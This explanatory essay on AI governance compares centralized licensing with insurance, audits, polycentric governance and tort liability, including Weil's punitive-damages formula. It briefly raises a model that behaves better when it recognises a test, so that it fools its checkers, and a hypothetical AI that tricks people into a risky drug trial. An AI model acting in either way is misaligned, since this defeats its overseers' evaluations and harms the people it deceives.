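# Polycentric and private alternatives to centralized AI licensing

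## What AI licensing is and what its critics would put in its place

AI licensing requires a company to get permission from a public authority before it trains or releases certain AI systems. Licensing is centralized when one authority gives that permission for a whole country. The proposals concern frontier developers, the few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that build the most capable general-purpose models. Supporters fear irreversible harms, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped to design. Critics, many of them libertarians, would divide oversight among courts, insurers, auditors, standards bodies and industry associations, and let jurisdictions compete over the rules. Rare catastrophes are the hard case for the critics, because insurers may be unable to price the risk and courts may be unable to compensate the victims.

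Under a licensing scheme, the law sets a threshold, usually an amount of computing power used in training, that excludes ordinary software. A developer planning a model above the threshold applies to the licensing authority and describes the model and its safeguards. The authority, or a tester it trusts, then examines the model for dangerous abilities. If the authority approves the model, it often attaches conditions, and it can revoke approval later if the developer breaks them or new evidence of danger emerges.

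Under a licensing system, a developer cannot release a model if the authority fails to act on its application. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed a weaker framework in which a federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, must evaluate each frontier model before release. The center cannot block the release, and if it misses its deadline, the developer may release the model anyway. The test is compulsory but is not a licence, and the institute observed that it is effective only to the extent that the center has the staff and tools to keep up.

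### From Altman to Amodei

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed AI licensing to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) reports that he wanted a new agency to license AI projects above "a certain scale of capabilities" and to have the power to revoke those licences. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, called for something similar soon afterwards.

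Congress created no such agency, and for some time Anthropic, a rival developer, asked for milder regulation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 the company foresaw grave risks but not their exact form, and that a law written too early might have produced pointless paperwork and missed the real danger. Anthropic therefore backed transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. These were meant to make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, so that legislators could later use the evidence to write more precise rules.

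By June 2026 Amodei thought that time had come, and cited the hacking abilities of Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview. He modeled his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Models above a computing threshold would have to be tested by a qualified third party for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release.

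On 30 November, Amodei (2026) gave a broader outline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, naming five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the whole frontier. He still opposes a general pause, but he now wants government to be able to step in earlier. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes him as wanting government to be able to block "internal frontier training/deployments" as well as commercial releases, through a defined administrative process that guards against arbitrary decisions. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access, an arrangement that Parekh (2026), in *AI*, says is modeled on bank supervision.

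The speed limit would require developers to wait before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recommends 60 to 90 days, but the company has so far adopted 14 for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The gap is a small piece of evidence about voluntary restraint in a race where, Amodei says, the leading American firms are rarely more than a few months apart. He told readers not to trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because "the defection of one company" is enough to endanger the public.

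Whether the November outline amounts to a licence depends partly on how it is drafted. A power to block leaves the developer free to proceed until somebody uses it. If testing is also compulsory, and the developer may not proceed until it is finished, the scheme is effectively a licence.

Congress had enacted no such law by early December 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, produced a draft that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In August, Suhas Subramanyam, also a Democrat, pressed for a September committee session on the FRONTIER Act, to which he hoped to add language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, including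 one that required outside audits, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). A draft from Senate negotiators came closer to licensing. It would impose a duty of care on AI firms, let the federal government block unsafe models, and also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), President Trump's opposition to regulation was an obstacle to all of these proposals. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and have promised to act, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto whatever they pass. Whether federal law should preempt state law remains a separate dispute. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay,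 calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wants any federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states may add to.

### What the critics object to

The oldest complaint is that regulators lack the knowledge they need. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the facts behind a good decision are scattered among many people, so no central office can collect them in time. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, applies this argument to AI in Hyperdimensional's *On Private Governance*. He argues that nobody yet knows how to formally evaluate an AI system's safety or reliability, so the first rules will probably be wrong, and governments change their rules slowly, often for good constitutional reasons. A second worry is capture, in which regulated companies come to steer their regulator. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017 and wrote the Brookings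 essay, watched broadcasters erode the public duties that came with their licences, while the licences kept competitors out. Critics also fear that whoever controls access to AI will control the technology.

Amodei concedes the Hayekian point and gives it as a reason for Anthropic's early caution, but he argues that the risks are now definite enough to test for. Wheeler's experience is a stronger argument against permits than against a public regulator. He wants a federal agency to enforce standards of behaviour on every AI developer, large or small, partly because licensing the biggest models does nothing about the free ones that anybody can download and alter.

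Critics of licensing who favor private arrangements differ in what they propose. In *The Case for Private AI Governance*, published in The Regulatory Review, Kevin Frazier, a fellow at Texas Law, argues for a system that is close to purely private. Each company would experiment with its own rules, users would move to the firms whose safeguards they like, and a firm could revise a bad policy without the formal consultations that bind an agency. Frazier admits that this needs a healthy market and that companies may hide what they learn. He would therefore add regulatory sandboxes, in which a firm shares information with government in return for lighter penalties for certain harms. Hemphill and Longstreet, in *How Private Governance Mitigates AI Risk*, also want industries to define their own best practices, but concede that voluntary codes lack effective means of enforcement.

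Frazier's mechanism works when the people harmed are customers who can leave. A customer who dislikes a chatbot's privacy policy can cancel. But if a model helps someone make a weapon, the victims have no subscription to cancel, and the paying customers may have had excellent service.

Ball wants private bodies to write and administer many of the rules, under government oversight and with transparency requirements. He says explicitly that this does not mean government by the AI industry. Several such bodies might compete for the same role, and in a later framework he proposes that the state license them. He calls trusting the field a risk worth taking. To explain his priorities, he compares the present to a spaceship on its way to found a colony on Mars, whose crew would be foolish to begin with environmental permits. A reader replied under the essay that the comparison fails if breaking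 the rule could kill the crew, since some AI regulation aims to prevent that kind of danger. This is a good objection, because trial and error finds better rules only if someone survives the errors to learn from them.

Ball and Amodei are closer than the labels suggest. Amodei's June proposal allows private testers that the government authorizes and inspects, an approach he calls "regulatory markets", and the November outline also allows licensed third parties. In Amodei's version, the government keeps the final say over the model itself. The Institute for Security and Technology doubts that private testers are worth the trouble at present, because with roughly five frontier developers to examine, a government team might be faster and more independent than an industry of assessors built from scratch.

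### Some economics and law

An externality is a harm that falls on people outside a transaction. For example, a household that heats with damp wood saves money on fuel, but its neighbours breathe the smoke. Most of the feared AI harms are externalities, and much of the argument is about how to make developers take harm to strangers into account.

Courts do it through tort law, under which an injured person can sue for damages. The usual ground is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. A shopkeeper who leaves spilt oil on the floor all afternoon will owe money to the customer who slips on it; one who mopped it up at once probably will not. The American judge Learned Hand put the test as a formula in 1947. A person is careless if the burden of a precaution, B, is smaller than the probability of harm, P, times the size of the loss, L:

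B < P × L

A shopkeeper should have bought a $20 mat if it would have removed a 1-in-100 chance of a $5,000 injury, because the expected loss was $50.

Under strict liability, a court does not ask whether the defendant took reasonable care. In many American states, a dog's owner pays for a bite even if the gate was shut and the dog had never bitten anyone. The difference matters for AI because under negligence a court must decide what counts as reasonable care in a field with few settled practices. Amodei prefers the fault-based rule. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that new regulation should not weaken existing tort liability and that complying with it should not shield a company from suits. Amodei also rejects the view that liability alone is enough to ensure safety. Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic's precautions are far too weak, agrees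 on both counts.

Two further ideas come from insurance. Moral hazard is the weaker incentive to take care when somebody else bears the loss. For example, a driver with full cover on a rental car worries less about tight parking spaces. Adverse selection occurs when the people most likely to claim are also the most likely to buy insurance. People who already know they need a crown are the most eager to buy dental insurance. If the insurer cannot tell them from other customers, it must charge everyone more, which drives away people with healthy teeth.

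### Four jobs and a chain

Governing a dangerous activity involves four jobs: setting a standard, checking compliance, imposing a consequence on those who fall short, and paying for harm when it happens anyway.

| Job | Under a central licence | Under private arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Set a standard | Legislature or licensing authority | Standards bodies and industry associations |
| Check compliance | The authority's testers | Auditors, certifiers, insurers' inspectors |
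| Impose a consequence | Refusal or revocation | Higher premiums, refusal of cover, loss of a certificate, expulsion from an association |
| Pay for harm | Nobody, unless victims sue | The developer, through liability, and its insurer |

Licensing does not by itself compensate people who are harmed, so even a country with a strict licensing authority still needs the mechanisms in the bottom row. The private column also depends partly on the state, because public courts impose liability and a legislature can widen or abolish it.

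Supporters of private arrangements expect insurance, auditing and standard-setting to link up on their own. A developer that may owe damages buys insurance, which replaces an uncertain large loss with a certain small one. The insurer takes on the risk and faces adverse selection and moral hazard. Audits help with both by letting the insurer identify dangerous applicants before selling a policy and check whether customers are still careful afterward. Auditors need something to audit against, so they create demand for standards.

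Suppose a developer has a 1-in-200 chance each year of owing $400 million. The expected loss is $2 million a year, and an insurer might charge $3 million to cover that loss plus its own expenses and profit. A safeguard that halves the chance reduces the expected loss by $1 million a year. If an auditor can confirm that the safeguard works, the insurer can cut the premium by about that much, and the developer will install the safeguard whenever it costs less than the discount. To a follower of Hayek, the attraction is that no official has to work out what the safeguard is worth.

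Calculating the expected loss from a catastrophe requires estimates of its probability and the size of the loss. Insurers usually estimate probability from past claims, but there are none for a catastrophe that has never happened. The developer's own loss is limited to what the company owns, so a firm that can pay $40 billion has no more reason to fear a $400 billion judgment than a $40 billion one. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof for the amount it cannot pay. A licensing authority must guess at the same probability before it rejects a model, but its refusal takes effect before the harm and does not depend on whether the developer could have paid.

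## The theory of governance by many independent centres

Hayek's point about scattered knowledge is a reason to distrust a central licensing office, but does not explain how separate courts, insurers and auditors would produce a coherent result. Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who opposed Soviet plans to direct science from above, tried to explain that. His book *The Logic of Liberty* (1951) contrasts scientists with women shelling peas side by side, whose output is the sum of what each one shells. Scientists adjust their plans as they read one another's results, so their work is coordinated although nobody directs it. Polanyi called such an order polycentric.

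*Markets as 'causal spread'* (2020), a post on the blog Club Troppo, retells his physical illustration, in which a weight hangs from a frame of straight rods fastened at the joints. To predict the frame's final shape, an engineer would have to work out how each rod pulls on all the others. The frame settles into that shape because every joint shifts in response to its neighbours. In a comment on the post, Paul Frijters objected that social systems react to pressure, but not always for the better, and that armies and space programmes also split large problems into small ones.

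Polanyi's partial answer, according to Aligica and Tarko (2012) in *Polycentricity*, was that scientists' independent efforts rarely go to waste because scientists share the ideal of truth. AI developers instead share a market, which rewards safety only as far as customers notice it and pay for it.

### Cities and their police

The political scientist Vincent Ostrom brought the idea into the study of government. American reformers of his time wanted to merge the dozens of overlapping cities, counties and special districts in a metropolitan area into one large unit. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) questioned this ideal, which was sometimes called "Gargantua". They argued that many formally independent centres might work together as a system, and that only observation could settle whether they did so in a given city. Public services also work best at different scales. A police patrol may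 suit a neighbourhood, while flood control may need to cover a whole river basin.

Vincent Ostrom (1972), in *Polycentricity*, wrote that a polycentric system would be efficient if each unit matched the scale of the effects it governs, units cooperated where several of them benefit, and there was some way to settle their disputes. He also admitted that the 1961 article had neglected the general rules within which independent units adjust to one another. Tarko (2015), in *Polycentric Governance*, makes those rules part of the definition and says that they must limit free riding and harm to outsiders. By that definition, AI auditors and insurers without such common rules are an example of private ordering but not of polycentric governance.

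The condition about scale poses a problem for critics of licensing. An engineered pathogen would spread across state lines, so a governing body that matches the scale of its effects would have to cover at least a nation. Smaller bodies could still handle smaller harms, such as a chatbot's bad tax advice.

Researchers could test the reformers' claim that large police departments give better service. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist married to Vincent, started in Indianapolis. Her team compared neighbourhoods served by small independent departments with similar neighbourhoods next door served by the large city department. The team went on to Chicago and St. Louis, and other researchers repeated the design in Grand Rapids and Nashville. A further survey covered residents of 109 cities with more than 10,000 people. Aligica and Tarko report that areas with a mixture of small, medium and large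 departments generally did better than cities with only one or two large ones. Elinor Ostrom's team found no large department that outperformed smaller ones in similar neighbourhoods across its measures.

A related study of 80 metropolitan areas found an exception. Police services were more efficient where only a few organisations ran the radio systems and crime laboratories.

These are good studies of ordinary policing, because residents know whether an officer came when they called and can recognize a bad department within months. The same surveys could not have shown which department was better prepared for a disaster that had never happened. Testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon requires scarce specialists and secret information, so it is probably more like running a crime laboratory than patrolling a street.

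### What keeps a commons alive

Elinor Ostrom's best-known work is about common-pool resources, such as fisheries, forests and irrigation water. It is hard to keep people from using such a resource, and whatever one person takes is lost to the others. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described communities that had shared these resources for generations without ruining them, which many economists had thought required control by the state or a private owner. She drew eight design principles from these communities.

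*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) checked the principles against 77 separate cases drawn from 91 later studies. It split three of the principles in two, making eleven. For each case, the review recorded whether management had succeeded and whether each principle was present, leaving a blank where the description was unclear. A case supports a principle if the community had it and succeeded, or lacked it and failed.

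| Design principle | Cases with data | Supporting cases per opposing case |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 38 | 11.7 |
| Users' benefits are in proportion to their contributions | 22 | 10.0 |
| It is clear who may use the resource | 63 | 5.3 |
| Rules fit local conditions | 30 | 5.0 |
| Somebody actively monitors | 63 | 3.8 |
| Disputes are quick and cheap to settle | 42 | 3.2 |
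| Users can help to change the rules | 49 | 2.8 |
| Penalties grow with the offence | 36 | 2.3 |
| The resource has clear boundaries | 42 | 2.2 |
| Government respects the users' right to organise | 51 | 2.2 |
| Small organisations sit within larger ones | 51 | 2.0 |

Accountable monitoring has the best record. In one Nepalese forest that the review describes, local households hired, paid and supervised the guards. In another, the local authorities paid the guards, villagers had no say over their work, and overcutting was becoming a problem by the end of the study. The households in the first forest would have lost their firewood if the guards had been lax, whereas most victims of a dangerous AI model would be strangers to its developer, so this evidence does not mean that a developer should choose its own auditor.

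The ratios are correlations, and causation can run in either direction. A study of 95 Indian forests, also in the review, found that guarded forests were in worse condition, apparently because villages hire guards after a forest has deteriorated.

Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, recoded 69 of the cases with a stricter test of success, which also required that users trust one another and avoid conflict. Successful communities had on average 8.7 of the eleven principles, and failures had 4.3. Every community with ten or eleven succeeded, but no single principle was enough. Only 27 cases had complete data, so the exact combinations that lead to success are uncertain. They also found that defining the users clearly matters more for mobile resources, such as tuna, and monitoring matters more for stationary ones, such as forests. An AI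 model that anyone can download is even more mobile than tuna, which makes its users hard to define.

Most of these communities were small. *Governing Large-scale Social-ecological Systems* compared five much larger cases, including the ozone layer, the Rhine and the Atlantic bluefin tuna. Boundaries, monitoring and sanctions still mattered, but the evidence on group size and on differences among users was mixed. In her last years, Elinor Ostrom applied polycentric ideas to climate change. She argued that cities, firms and regions should not wait for a global treaty, because many emissions cuts bring local benefits, such as cleaner air, and people can learn from each attempt. She acknowledged that some would free-ride, that polluting industries could move elsewhere, and that certificates might be unreliable.

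### A stock exchange without the courts

The Ostroms studied arrangements in which public bodies played a large part. Other scholars study how much people can achieve without them. Hemphill and Longstreet, following the economist Edward Stringham, define private governance as the private enforcement, self-regulation and informal means by which people create order and protect property. Bruce Benson has written about the courts that medieval merchants ran for themselves, and Peter Leeson about the written rules of pirate crews. Stringham's strongest example is the early stock market in London.

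In 1734 Parliament passed Barnard's Act, which voided options and many other bargains for future delivery of stock. Brokers kept trading them in the coffee houses of Exchange Alley. If a trader agreed to buy stock next month and its price then fell, he could refuse to pay, and no court would make him. The other traders responded by refusing to deal with him. They called a defaulter a "lame duck" and posted his name on a board.

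This worked while the traders all knew each other. As the crowd grew, the regulars wanted to keep unreliable people out, and in the early 1760s about 150 of them rented Jonathan's coffee house for their own use. A broker they excluded sued and won. In 1773 the traders opened their own building and charged sixpence a day for entry. In 1801 they turned it into a club for subscribing members, and by 1812 it had a printed rulebook.

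Members paid debts that no court would enforce because they would lose their membership if they defaulted. Suppose membership brought a broker £300 a year and money earned 10% interest. Membership was then worth £300 ÷ 0.10 = £3,000 to him. He would not give it up to escape a debt of £1,000, but he might to escape one of £10,000.

The club could use the threat of expulsion because it knew its members and they expected to trade again. Anyone owed money knew at once when a payment was missed. Small offenders could get a bad reputation before being expelled, and from 1801 the club could exclude anyone. It also had an advantage that AI lacks, because defaulters mostly hurt other members, who had every reason to punish them. This history makes private governance look somewhat better than it was, because the exchange relied on ordinary property law for its building, and clubs that collapsed early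 left fewer records.

### Frontier AI against the same conditions

The members would be easy to identify at the top of the industry, where there are only about five frontier developers and their training runs need data centres too large to hide from suppliers. They would be harder to identify a little further down, because a company a year behind may soon build the kind of system that caused alarm when the leaders built it, and unknown numbers of people modify models that are free to download.

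The leading developers also deal with one another repeatedly. They hire each other's staff, buy from the same chip makers and expect to compete for years, so a good reputation has some value. But the London reasoning applies only if a developer gains less by breaking the rules than by remaining a member. A developer that expects a few months' lead to decide the whole market may value that lead more than anything an association can offer. A large enough catastrophe might also leave no later chance to punish anyone.

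Monitoring an AI company takes more work than monitoring farmers who share water. In a Peruvian irrigation system that Cox and colleagues describe, farmers water one section of land at a time, so the others can see anyone who takes water out of turn. An AI company trains a model inside its own buildings and often uses it there for months before selling it. Outsiders can test the product, but to learn what happened before its release they need the company's records or permission to work in its offices, as Amodei's embedded evaluators would have.

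Graduated sanctions would be simple to draft. An association might start with a private warning, then publish the breach, suspend the member's certificate and finally expel the member. This approach suits late reports and sloppy security, which give the association time to react. It fails if the first serious breach causes a disaster, so the association would have to detect and penalize earlier failings, such as a skipped test.

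The most obvious thing AI developers lack is the power to exclude. The London brokers controlled the room where they traded, but no association of developers controls anything that a developer cannot do without. Chip makers and cloud companies do control such things, and expulsion from an association would hurt a developer if these companies served only members in good standing. But they would be turning away large customers, and an agreement among rivals to cut off a competitor could bring an antitrust suit.

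### The lowest stretch of the wall

Suppose that an association overcame all this and signed up nearly everyone. Whether "nearly" is good enough depends on how individual efforts combine, a question that the economist Jack Hirshleifer took up in 1983. He imagined a low-lying island, Anarchia, where each family builds the sea wall along its own piece of shore. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so higher walls elsewhere make no difference. If xᵢ is the effort of family i, then

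protection = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

For other goods the efforts simply add up:

protection = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

Cuts in greenhouse gases add up. A city that makes none adds to the problem but does not undo its neighbour's cuts, so Elinor Ostrom could reasonably tell cities to start without a treaty. Protection against the misuse of AI is closer to a sea wall, which protects only as well as its lowest section, because an attacker can look for the least protected model.

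Ten developers might have equally capable models, with nine blocking 99% of requests for help with a weapon and the tenth blocking 40%. The average block rate of 93.1% would look respectable in an industry report, but an attacker who finds the tenth developer would get help 60% of the time.

Accidents follow a slightly different rule, because any of the ten can cause one. Let each careful developer have a 0.1% chance of a catastrophic accident in a year, and the careless one a 10% chance. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is

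1 − (0.999⁹ × 0.90) ≈ 10.8%

Halving the risk at all nine careful firms lowers the total only to 10.4%, while halving it at the careless firm alone lowers the total to 5.9%. The careful firms would therefore do better to spend money on their rival's safeguards than on their own, so an association that shares safety techniques freely could be useful.

Hirshleifer expected voluntary effort on sea walls to fall short by less than it does when the result depends on the total of everyone's efforts, because a family that skimps on its wall floods its own fields too. A careless AI developer, by contrast, keeps the revenue from an early release, while most of the damage falls on other people.

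### Overlapping checks and developers outside them

A defender of polycentric governance can reply that the careless developer would rarely face just one control. If its auditor misses a defect, its insurer's inspector or a large customer may find it, whereas no one else would check for defects that a single licensing office missed. If three checkers each miss 10% of dangerous defects and their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same defect only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. A single licensing office would have to catch 99.9% of dangerous defects to do as well.

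The result depends heavily on the checkers being independent. Suppose each checker still misses 10% of defects, but half of those misses come from a flaw in a test they all use. Together, the three then miss about 5%, fifty times as many as before, and a fourth checker using the same test would barely help.

AI checkers could easily share flaws of this kind. They may run the same few public tests or rely on the same documents from the developer, and a model that behaves better when it recognises a test may mislead every checker who uses a recognisable one. Commercial pressure can also make them all more lenient. Overlap between checkers is most useful when they differ in their methods, their information and who pays them. A licensing office that relies on the same tests would miss the same problems, so shared flaws weaken the case for many centres but don't show that one centre would be better.

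Overlap also does nothing about a developer that stays outside every scheme. Such a firm needs no certificate if its customers never ask for one, and no insurance if no law or contract requires it. Other companies can still put pressure on it, as when a cloud company demands an audit before renting out computers or a bank demands one before lending. But a well-funded firm that owns its chips and gives its model away has little need of either. Courts can still hold it liable, but only after the harm has occurred, and victims can recover no more than the firm is able to pay.

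National licensing and private associations differ most over domestic firms that decline to join an association. A licence would bind such a firm whether it agreed or not, while an association can only try to persuade it or shut it out. If the firm were abroad, the licensing office could restrict the model's sale at home but could not stop the training, and people could still download copies. Private associations have much the same gap with foreign developers.

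## Strict liability and the limits of what a developer can pay

Tort law applies even to developers that join no voluntary scheme. How much safety it produces depends on the rule courts apply and on how much money the developer has.

### How damages change behaviour

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that could cause an accident costing strangers $1 billion. The developer can release the model untested, test it first, or test it first and monitor its users.

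| Precaution | Cost | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $100 million | $100 million |
| Testing | $20 million | 4% | $40 million | $60 million |
| Testing and monitoring | $50 million | 2% | $20 million | $70 million |

Testing alone has the lowest total cost. Under strict liability the developer pays for the precautions and for the harm, so the cheapest choice for society is also the cheapest for the developer. Under negligence, a court using Learned Hand's formula would call the developer careless for skipping the tests, which cost $20 million and prevent $60 million of expected harm. The court would not object to the lack of monitoring, which costs another $30 million and prevents only $20 million of expected harm. The developer again chooses testing, because it then owes no damages.

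The two rules differ in who bears the remaining $40 million. Say the model would earn $50 million before any of these costs. Under negligence, the developer spends $20 million on tests, keeps $30 million and releases the model, while strangers bear an expected loss of $40 million. Under strict liability, the developer would face total costs of $60 million and would hold the model back, which leaves society $10 million better off. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that both rules can make people careful, but only strict liability also makes them consider how much of a risky activity to do.

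A court could decide that releasing the model was itself careless, but courts rarely do. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants tort law to be the main way of governing AI, gives an example in Filan (2024), *28 - Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. When a driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk, speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have been enough. Weil expects courts to be just as reluctant to ask whether a company should have built a narrower kind of AI. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, adds that negligence liability encourages developers to take only well-established precautions, whereas making them pay for all the harm they cause gives them a reason to invent new ones.

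Strict liability can also stop releases that would benefit society. If the model in the example gave another $30 million of benefit to people who pay nothing for it, releasing it would be worth $20 million to society, but the developer would still hold it back. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), thinks this is especially likely with general-purpose models, whose benefits spread far beyond their paying users. He would rely mainly on negligence, which lets a court take those benefits into account.

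Weil and Shavell would both subsidise the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan doubts that a subsidy could be precise enough. He gives the example of a model that answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer owes damages whenever somebody uses the answer for self-harm, it will train the model to refuse such questions too often, however large its grant. This argument is good for everyday answers but weaker for the worst dangers, since few people lose anything when a model won't design a pathogen. For hacking, its strength is somewhere in between, because defenders search for the same flaws as attackers.

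### Harm beyond the firm's assets

The case for strict liability assumes that the developer can pay for the harm it causes. Consider a firm with $50 billion in assets and a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million, but the firm can lose only its $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $5 million. A $20 million precaution that halves the chance would reduce the expected harm by $50 million but the firm's expected loss by only $2.5 million, so a firm that considered only its own money would not buy it.

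Under strict liability, the firm would need $400 billion in assets before the precaution paid for itself. Under negligence it would need only $200 billion, because taking the precaution would eliminate its liability instead of halving it. A firm worth $300 billion might therefore be more careful under negligence, if it expected a court to notice the missing precaution. Strict liability also does much less to discourage the activity itself, since the firm counts only $5 million of the $100 million when it decides whether to go ahead.

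Whether a developer can pay depends on the size of the loss. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked which developers a $20 billion judgment would bankrupt. He chose that figure because it is about the most that commercial insurers cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions and could have paid, while small startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not have. The outcome for OpenAI and Anthropic was uncertain because their survival would have depended on whether investors put in more money after a disaster.

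Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, expected developers' limited assets to be the main problem but concluded that they were not. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion in cash to cover accidents. He thinks the race for market share distorts their decisions more. That is plausible at $20 billion, but a $1 trillion loss would exceed the net assets of every company he examined. If the race matters as much as he thinks, larger damages will also change behaviour less than their size suggests.

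One response is to accept that developers can pay only so much. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes strict liability up to a cap, with compulsory insurance to ensure that compensation can be paid. He doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers more careful, though it might reduce how much AI they develop. Weil rejects a cap because he wants developers to bear the whole risk, even where nobody could pay for the harm.

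### Weil's charge for near misses

The first part of Weil's plan is for courts or legislatures to treat the training and release of some advanced models as an abnormally dangerous activity, a legal category that includes blasting with dynamite. Strict liability applies to harm caused by the special dangers of such an activity. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares a developer to a neighbour whose pet tiger bites off your hand.

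Strict liability alone does not solve the problem of the $50 billion firm, so the second part concerns punitive damages, which a court adds to a victim's compensation. Nobody can collect a judgment after a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer or destroys the courts. Weil therefore proposes that courts impose punitive damages earlier, in smaller cases where the same kind of failure could have done much more harm.

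He imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug and tricks people into taking part. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in all. A jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk was $2 billion, so each victim would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives the general formula:

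S = N × (C_P ÷ C_T) × (E_P ÷ E_A)

- S is the punitive award to one plaintiff.
- N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate.
- C_P is the plaintiff's own compensation.
- C_T is the total compensable harm that the developer should have expected to cause.
- E_P measures how closely the plaintiff's kind of injury is tied to the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk, and 0.2 if they reduce the risk by only 10%.
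- E_A is the average of that measure over all the compensable harms.

Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe and a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $100 million accident. There is only one kind of accident, so E_P and E_A are equal and cancel out. Then

N = $10 trillion ÷ 1,000,000 = $10 million

C_T = $100 million ÷ 1,000 = $100,000

S = $10 million × ($100 million ÷ $100,000) = $10 billion

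If the accident happens, the developer owes $100 million in compensation and $10 billion in punitive damages. Before release, it faces a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying the $10 billion, an expected cost of $10 million, which equals N. The developer now has as much reason as society to reduce the catastrophic risk.

The $2 billion in punitive damages in Weil's drug trial is a little too low by this standard. It equals the expected cost of the catastrophe, which is correct only if the accident was certain to happen. If the accident had a one-in-ten chance of happening, the total should have been $20 billion.

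The award also moves in step with the estimated chance of catastrophe:

| Estimated chance of catastrophe | N | Punitive award |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $1 million | $1 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | $10 million | $10 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | $100 billion |

Experts disagree about these chances by much more than a factor of ten. Weil first replies that anyone who wants to reduce AI risk, including a licensing official, must estimate it. He argues that a jury has better information for this because a particular system has already failed in a particular way. He adds that juries need not be accurate, as long as their errors are not biased in one direction.

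The second reply, that jury errors average out, fails when an award exceeds what the developer owns, because bankruptcy limits what it pays on excessive awards without raising the awards that are too low. Suppose the right award is $40 billion, and half of juries would award $10 billion and the other half $70 billion. The average award is right, but a developer with $50 billion can pay only $50 billion of the larger one, so its average payment is $30 billion.

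Rare accidents cause the same difficulty. If the developer halves the chance of the $100 million accident and does nothing about the catastrophe, the formula doubles the award to $20 billion and the expected cost stays at $10 million. Weil intends this, because it stops developers from profiting by preventing only the smaller accidents that warn of a catastrophe. But once the chance of the accident falls below about one in 5,000, the award passes $50 billion and the firm in the earlier example can no longer pay it in full, so the judgment-proof problem returns in the cases that were supposed to solve it.

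Weil admits that the plan depends on near misses. If a model is likely either to work well or to fail catastrophically, with nothing in between, its developer can expect never to pay. He also concedes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that companies might work hard to eliminate small accidents without much reducing the risk of catastrophe, and he would have juries give heavy weight to how closely the two risks are tied. But the formula uses that measure only relative to its average, so it shifts the charge towards the accidents most closely tied to the catastrophe and cannot help if none of a model's small accidents has much to do with it.

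### What a court would have to accept

American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and a developer that followed the usual precautions probably showed neither. The Supreme Court also limits their size. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it struck down a punitive award of $145 million on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards more than nine times the compensation would satisfy due process. Weil's $10 billion is a hundred times the compensation, and the awards in his drug trial are two hundred times. At nine times the compensation, punitive damages for the $100 million accident would be $900 million, and the developer's expected cost would fall from $10 million to $900,000.

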